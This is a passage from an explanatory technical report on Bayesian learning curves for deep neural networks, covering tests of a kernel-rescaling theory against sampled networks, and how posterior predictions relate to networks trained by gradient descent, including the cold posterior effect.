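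With the cross-entropy loss, training accuracy rose from 93% for one hidden layer to over 99% for five, while test accuracy fell from 75% to 73.5%. The theory reproduced both trends. For this loss, the theory needs a Gaussian approximation, which changed the result by less than 1% in the one case checked by sampling.

The theory also makes a more detailed prediction for convolutional networks: a finite number of channels should change the mean prediction differently for each image. Baglioni and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network and a four-layer erf network to tell pullovers from coats, again with 500 images. Reducing the number of channels lowered the training error and raised the test error, as predicted. At 125 channels, a load of 4, they compared the sampled network with the infinite-width one on 400 separate test images. The theory reproduced much of the variation between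 images in how far the mean and variance shifted from their infinite-width values.

The agreement was looser for convolutional networks with ten classes. For a three-layer erf network, the theory predicted that training accuracy rises as the number of channels falls, and that test accuracy has a shallow maximum at an intermediate number. Both predictions were right, although many mean outputs shifted less than predicted. For a ReLU network that averages over positions in its last layer, the predicted accuracies were too low on both training and test images, largely because the theory overestimated the increase in variance.

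### Mean-field scaling

Baglioni and colleagues also tested the rescaled kernel in mean-field scaling, where the hidden layers adapt strongly. In both scalings, they sampled ReLU networks with four hidden layers trained on 1,000 images of cars and planes. They divided the temperature by N for mean-field scaling.

The theory predicted the test error well in both scalings. Mean-field networks had substantially lower error, nearly all because of lower variance. At a width of 4,000, the last hidden layer's kernel had clear blocks, one for each class. The rescaled kernel has no such blocks but still predicted the test error accurately.

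If most of the gain comes from lower variance, averaging the outputs of many posterior draws should give about the same error under either scaling. This may not hold for other networks, even on the same two classes. In Lauditi and colleagues' one-layer tests, the adapted kernel usually beat the Gaussian process's mean prediction too.

The sampling evidence is also weaker here because the temperature is very low. For one network of width 2,500 at T = 0.00004, two runs of eight million steps still gave different average errors, and the Gelman–Rubin statistic was about 1.4. Most outputs on individual test images were near their predicted values, but a small group was clearly off. The same pattern appeared in runs closer to convergence, so it may not be a sampling error. It could reflect adaptation that a single scale factor can't describe.

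### Gradual drift on Gaussian data

On Gaussian data at load 2.5, the theory is very accurate for one hidden layer and gets steadily worse as layers are added. With ReLU, the discrepancy is visible beyond three layers. Baglioni and colleagues suggest several possible causes. The ansatz may give the wrong probability for large fluctuations of the kernel's scale, and these errors could accumulate from layer to layer. The prior may also fluctuate more in some directions than in others, which the ansatz ignores. Or the networks may be too small, since finite-size effects also build up with depth.

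They expect errors to grow in proportion to L, as the error bound does in the layer-by-layer reduction of Bayes-optimal deep networks to linear models. If so, the image tasks should also show the drift at greater depths than those tested.

The target may also matter, because the labels in the Gaussian task depend on a single direction of the input, which a finite network can amplify but a rescaled kernel can't. Sampling larger networks at the same load would help decide between these explanations. If the drift shrinks as N and P grow together, the ansatz isn't the cause.

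### A sudden drop after a long plateau

The theory fails differently at T = 0.01 in ReLU networks trained on the car and plane images at load 2.5. The sampled errors follow the theory up to five hidden layers. From six layers on, the training and test errors drop abruptly, while the rescaled kernel and the Gaussian process predict smooth curves.

The individual runs explain part of this. At these depths, the errors first plateau, fluctuating around steady values as they would at equilibrium, and then fall to a lower level and stay there. The plateau lasts a few hundred samples with the No-U-Turn Sampler but can last millions of Langevin steps. Averages over the plateau alone agree with the theory and continue the trend from shallower networks.

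Baglioni and colleagues repeated the experiment with two more samplers to check that the drop was not caused by one sampling method. One adds an accept-or-reject step to Langevin sampling, which removes its step-size error. The other, preconditioned Crank–Nicolson, uses no gradients. It mixes the current weights with a small amount of a fresh draw from the prior, then accepts or rejects the result based on the change in training loss. All four samplers gave consistent results. The drop also became more pronounced when N and P increased together at the same load, so it does not seem to disappear in large networks.

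This behaviour suggests a metastable state like that of the binary perceptron. For the perceptron, though, the replica theory describes both the metastable state and the true equilibrium. The theory based on the Wishart ansatz has only one solution for each dataset and load, which describes the state the runs eventually leave. Baglioni and colleagues never saw a run return to the plateau, which suggests that the lower state is the true equilibrium, but they know of no mechanism that explains it.

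A run that ended on the plateau would have appeared to confirm the theory, because the block estimates of the statistical error level off there just as they do at equilibrium, and the outputs for individual test images are close to their predicted values. The No-U-Turn Sampler leaves the plateau quickly, so its results are more reliable. It was used alongside Langevin sampling for erf networks on both image datasets and for ReLU networks on Gaussian data. The curves for ReLU networks on images at T = 0.1 come from Langevin runs alone, and these include the same architecture, task and load that produced the drop at lower temperature. Their agreement with the theory is therefore less certain than the R² of about 0.998 suggests.

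### How far the evidence reaches

For a fully connected network with one output, the theory differs from the Gaussian process only through one number, Q. Each point in the plots of error against depth therefore tests little more than the value of Q, and a theory with the wrong mechanism but the right Q would also match. The results for individual images, especially in convolutional networks, are a stronger test because many separate predictions have to be right at once.

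The fully connected networks in the main tests are small, and their training sets are tiny by current standards. Keeping the load at 2.5 while training on all 60,000 MNIST images would require 24,000 units per layer. Baglioni and colleagues estimate that sampling is feasible at a load of about 1 with 10,000 or more units per layer and as many examples. Sampling at that size would be a much stronger test. Most of the tasks have only two classes, and telling 0s from 1s is one of the easiest tasks in image recognition. The ten-class experiments use 500 images, or 50 per class.

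Most of this evidence comes from one group. Rosalba Pacelli and Pietro Rotondo co-wrote the 2023, 2024 and 2026 papers, which both propose the theories and test them. Two comparisons by other groups agree with these results. Li and Sompolinsky tested ReLU networks, and Rubin, Fischer and colleagues found that a rescaled kernel predicts the loss about as well as adaptive theories do. Both comparisons used about 100 training examples or fewer, so they provide little evidence about very deep networks at high load, where the sampled errors differ from the theory's predictions. Baglioni and colleagues have published their code and data, and another group would do well to start by repeating the runs at six or more layers.

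## Do Bayesian learning curves describe networks trained by gradient descent?

A Bayesian learning curve describes networks trained by gradient descent only if training favours the same functions as the posterior. The curve describes an average over the posterior, and its formulas contain no learning rate or stopping time. Few people who use neural networks sample from a posterior. They start one network from random weights, run an optimiser on small batches of data, and usually stop once the error on held-out examples no longer improves.

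### Gradient descent with noise and weight decay

The Langevin sampler, which reaches the posterior in the long run, is gradient descent with added noise and a term from the prior. For a Gaussian prior with variance g, this term is −(T/g)θ, which shrinks every weight towards zero and is known as weight decay. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of the sampler with momentum. At zero temperature and without the paper's refinements, this version is the same algorithm as stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, a standard optimiser. Ordinary training leaves out the added noise, often uses a different amount of weight decay, and takes far less time.

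A model with two weights shows why the time matters. Let the output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let the only training example have input (1, 0) and label 1. Take g = 1 and T = 0.001, and start both weights with variance g₀ = 0.04. The steps are very small, and time t is their number multiplied by their size. The gradient moves w₁ towards 1, and by time 5 the misfit is below 1% of its initial value. The example contains no information about w₂, so only noise and weight decay act on it, and its variance is

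g + (g₀ − g) e^(−2Tt/g)

This is 0.05 at time 5 and 0.87 at time 1,000. A network that stops training at time 5 has fitted its data, but its output for the input (0, 1) still has almost as much scatter as at the start.

SGD has its own noise because it computes each gradient on a random batch of examples. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that SGD would be equivalent to Langevin sampling if the strength of this noise were constant and equal in all directions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant learning rate settles into a stationary distribution around an optimum, and that suitable settings make this distribution approximate the posterior.

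In an overparameterised network, the noise differs greatly from Langevin noise. Example μ contributes −(y_μ − f(x_μ)) ∇f(x_μ) to the gradient, so the noise scales with the misfits y_μ − f(x_μ) and stays in the space spanned by the P vectors ∇f(x_μ). With a million weights and 1,000 examples, at least 999,000 directions have no noise at any given moment. If the network fits every label exactly, the noise vanishes. Huang and Deng conclude that training need not reach any Gibbs distribution.

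Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, replace the batch noise with an idealised noise that acts equally on all directions in function space. They calculate that training with this noise tends to learn fastest in the directions that the most weight settings can produce, which for ReLU networks are smooth directions. The effect grows with the noise and disappears without it, so it would not explain a similar bias in noiseless gradient descent.

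### From the tangent kernel to the posterior

Avidan, Li and Sompolinsky (2023), in *Connecting NTK and NNGP*, work out the Langevin dynamics for infinitely wide networks trained on a fixed number of examples. *Physical Review E* published the work in 2025. The calculation uses a P × P matrix

D(t, t′) = e^(−T|t−t′|/g) ⟨ ∇f(t) · ∇f(t′) ⟩

whose entries are inner products between the output's gradient for one training input at time t and its gradient for another at time t′. The average is over weights that move under noise and weight decay alone. If f(t) lists the average outputs on the training inputs, then

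f(t) = ∫₀ᵗ D(t, t′) ( y − f(t′) ) dt′

At low temperature and times much shorter than g/T, D is nearly constant and equal to the tangent kernel matrix Θ. Differentiating the equation gives df/dt = Θ(y − f), and the mean prediction for a new input x₀ is

Θ₀ᵀ Θ⁻¹ ( I − e^(−Θt) ) y

where Θ₀ lists the tangent kernel between x₀ and each training input. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) had explained this behaviour for gradient descent without noise. A very wide network moves so little from its starting weights that its output is effectively a linear function of them.

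At times much longer than g/T, f no longer changes and the integral of D tends to K/T, where K is the NNGP kernel matrix. The equation becomes f = K(y − f)/T. Its solution, K(K + T I)⁻¹y, is the posterior mean of the Gaussian process, so a training run that starts with a different kernel ends with the NNGP kernel.

How much this changes the predictions depends on the activation and the weight variances. Avidan and colleagues solved the equations numerically for two classes of CIFAR-10 images. For erf units with a small initial variance and a large prior variance, the slow phase raised the accuracy of the mean prediction by 10%. With a large initial variance and a small prior variance, accuracy was 12% higher at the end of the fast phase than at equilibrium. For ReLU, the predictions at the end of each phase do not depend on the two variances, but the error can rise and fall between those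 two points. In linear networks the two kernels are proportional, so the mean prediction stays the same throughout the slow phase.

The scatter between networks differs too. At the end of noiseless training, the variance of the output over random starting weights is

v(x₀) + ( Θ⁻¹Θ₀ − K⁻¹k₀ )ᵀ K ( Θ⁻¹Θ₀ − K⁻¹k₀ )

Here v is the Gaussian process variance at T = 0, and v, K and k₀ are all computed with the initial weight variance g₀. The other term cannot be negative, so trained networks vary at least as much as draws from the corresponding posterior. That term is zero if only the output weights change, because Θ is then proportional to K. This is why, as Cohen and colleagues note, training only the last layer of a very wide network is equivalent to sampling from the NNGP posterior.

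The calculation does not extend to the proportional regime, where the hidden layers adapt. In that regime, *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) describes the Bayesian theories of Li and Sompolinsky and their successors as equilibrium results, and studies the out-of-equilibrium dynamics of linear networks instead.

### Does SGD find the same functions as the posterior?

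Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two distributions directly. Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units and was trained on 10,000 MNIST images to tell odd digits from even ones. They defined a network's function as its labels for 100 test images, which allows about 10³⁰ different functions. They trained the network a million times from random starts, stopping as soon as it classified every training image correctly, and counted how often each function appeared. For comparison, they drew a million functions from the Gaussian process posterior.

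The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both the Gaussian process and SGD, and their frequencies typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.61% for the Gaussian process and 1.88% for SGD. The tangent kernel gave 1.69%, but it missed functions that accounted for about a third of the SGD runs.

The agreement also held for other optimisers, convolutional networks and a recurrent network for film reviews. Mingard and colleagues added max-pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small patch, to a convolutional network for clothing images. The network's error under the Adam optimiser fell from 2.25% to 1.96%, and the best function they found became more probable under both Adam and the Gaussian process.

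This is good evidence that the prior, more than the optimiser, determines which functions a network learns on these tasks. It is weaker evidence about individual functions. Mingard and colleagues report that errors on different test images are nearly independent, so multiplying the error rates of single images gives a good estimate of a function's probability. Much of the agreement therefore arises because both methods misclassify the same images most often. The comparison also used the infinite-width posterior, although the load was about 10, so it did not test whether SGD resembles the posterior of the finite network.

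### Why cold posteriors often predict better

Wenzel and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion the same year. They sampled the posterior of a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and of a recurrent network on film reviews. They then raised the posterior, including the prior, to the power 1/τ. Their papers and later ones call τ the temperature, but the T in this report divides only the loss. Setting τ = 0.1 is equivalent to counting every example ten times and dividing the variance of a Gaussian prior by ten.

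At temperature τ = 1, averaging over the posterior of the image network gave worse predictions than a single network trained with SGD. Accuracy improved markedly below τ = 0.1, and at τ = 0.0001 the average still predicted better than both the τ = 1 posterior and the single network. The best values for film reviews were between 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues found that many earlier papers had used cold posteriors with little comment, one of them because of a coding mistake.

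A Bayes-optimal student cannot benefit from cooling, so the assumed prior, the assumed likelihood or the sampling must be wrong. As a check, Wenzel and colleagues generated synthetic data from a network's own prior. On these data, a temperature of τ = 1 was best, and their sampler agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) disputed the need for cooling. It used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the full training set, with far more computation, and found near-optimal performance at τ = 1. Cooling sometimes made the predictions worse. The paper attributes most of the reported benefit of cooling to data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image. An image and its copies contain more information than the image alone, but the usual loss counts them as one example, and cooling partly corrects for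 this.

These samples may not represent the whole posterior either. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) compared three of the sampling runs. Their accuracies on some kinds of corrupted image differed by up to 8%, far more than accuracy varied within a run, so the runs were apparently exploring different regions of the posterior.

Data augmentation can strengthen the cold posterior effect, and *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) derives conditions under which it does. But augmentation doesn't fully explain the effect. Nabarro and others found in 2022 that the effect can persist when the likelihood treats augmentation correctly, according to *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026). Cooling remains common with augmented data. For instance, *Parameter Expanded Stochastic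 Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2025) uses a temperature of τ = 0.01.

*A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) gives another explanation, which is that benchmark labels are curated. Suppose a dataset includes an image only if three people independently give it the same label. The probability that all three choose a given label is the cube of the probability that one does. The correct likelihood is then the usual one cubed, which is equivalent to dividing the temperature of the likelihood by three.

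Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, similarly argue that common priors assume far too much label noise for datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. In Gaussian process regression, cooling the posterior to a temperature τ < 1 multiplies the kernel and the noise variance by τ, which leaves the mean prediction unchanged and shrinks the predictive variance. The cooled posterior is therefore the exact posterior for a different prior and noise level, so Adlam and colleagues compare tuning the temperature to the common practice of fitting a prior to the data.

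The approximation to the posterior also matters. Cheng and colleagues varied τ from 1 down to 10⁻⁷ on three image datasets without augmentation, using four families of prior and several fast approximations. The prior family made little difference. The effect of lowering τ was pronounced for mean-field variational methods, which treat all the weights as independent, and varied among the other approximations. Since none of these methods samples the exact posterior, the experiments cannot show how cold the exact posterior should be.

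This affects which predicted curve to compare with a trained network, but it does not contradict the statistical-mechanics theories, which predict the error at any temperature. A low-temperature curve is the natural choice when labels are nearly noise-free, and Baglioni and colleagues call the low-temperature posterior a useful proxy for how well an architecture generalises. However, their experiments sampled that posterior and did not compare it with networks trained in the ordinary way.

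### Which features of the curve carry over

Bayesian learning curves usually do not match the absolute error of a single network trained by gradient descent. In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error, a small learning rate and no weight decay. The fully connected network had three layers of 2,048 units, and the convolutional ones had eight layers of 512 channels. The table gives their test accuracies for networks with the factor 1/√N outside the weights, as in this account. For the kernel methods, they chose the regularisation strength, which is equivalent to a temperature, on held-out data.

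| Architecture | One network | Average of 64 networks | NNGP kernel | Tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2% | 58.1% | 58.6% | 58.3% |
| Convolutional, separate output weights for each position | 60.7% | 71.3% | 66.7% | 66.8% |
| Convolutional, averaging over positions | 80.6% | 85.2% | 78.0% | 77.0% |

A single fully connected network did much worse than either kernel, but the average of 64 networks did almost as well as both. The load was 22, so there was no reason to expect the infinite-width limit to hold. The rescaling theory offers an explanation, since at T = 0 it predicts that finite width changes the scatter of a fully connected network's outputs but not their mean. It predicts that the mean also changes in convolutional networks, and the averages of the trained convolutional networks did differ from the kernels. These matches are only qualitative, because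 the theory describes posterior draws rather than networks trained by gradient descent.

Rankings agree better, with the three architectures in the same order for single networks, averages and kernels, although averaging over positions gains 20 percentage points for a single network and only 11 for the NNGP kernel. With well-chosen regularisation, the NNGP kernel usually outperformed the tangent kernel, including on CIFAR-100 and FashionMNIST. The NNGP kernel is therefore a reasonable first guide for comparing architectures, but not for predicting whether a finite network will beat its kernel. Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, had already noted that infinite Bayesian networks performed much worse than the best finite networks trained with SGD, and attributed this to their fixed kernels.

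In the cases that are easiest to compare, error changes with width in the direction the theory predicts. Posterior theory predicts that error falls with width when s is above 1, and Pacelli and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues found that accuracy rose with width for fully connected networks and for convolutional networks that average over positions. Convolutional networks with separate output weights did best at an intermediate width. When the test images were shifted, a wide network of this kind lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one, while a narrower one with 128 channels and weight decay was much more robust. This fits the prediction that such a network can recognise a patch that has moved only if it has a finite number of channels, but the weight decay may have contributed.

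There is also a theoretical reason to expect similar exponents. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the NNGP and tangent kernels of a fully connected network have the same eigenfunctions. The power-law result of Bordelon and colleagues then implies that, unless the target is very smooth, the error at T = 0 falls with the same exponent for both kernels and only the constant factor differs. The student networks that Nguyen and Barbier trained with Adam also largely followed the Bayes-optimal exponents when their width was well chosen. Most of the evidence for similar exponents comes from very wide networks and artificial teachers.

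The posterior has no counterpart to the learning rate. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues found that a large learning rate can make even wide networks behave differently from their corresponding kernels. It raised accuracy by about two percentage points in the fully connected network and in the network that averages over positions. Mingard and colleagues found that batch size also changes how often Adam finds each function, but that adjusting the learning rate can compensate for this.

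Stopping training early roughly corresponds to regression at a positive temperature. For a mode of the tangent kernel matrix with eigenvalue η, training for a time t recovers a fraction 1 − e^(−ηt) of the labels' component along that mode, while regression at temperature T recovers η/(η + T). These fractions are similar if T is about 1/t, and Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues confirmed a close correspondence for several architectures. A fixed training time on the summed loss E should therefore change the exponent of the learning curve in the same way as a fixed positive temperature.

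The correspondence applies only to networks that behave like their kernels. The convolutional network with separate output weights reached 61.3% accuracy with weight decay alone and 75.9% with weight decay and early stopping, well above both kernels. Augmentation, weight decay, a large learning rate and early stopping together raised the fully connected network's accuracy from 46.2% to 69.4%, while the NNGP kernel reached only 62.4% with augmentation and better preprocessing.
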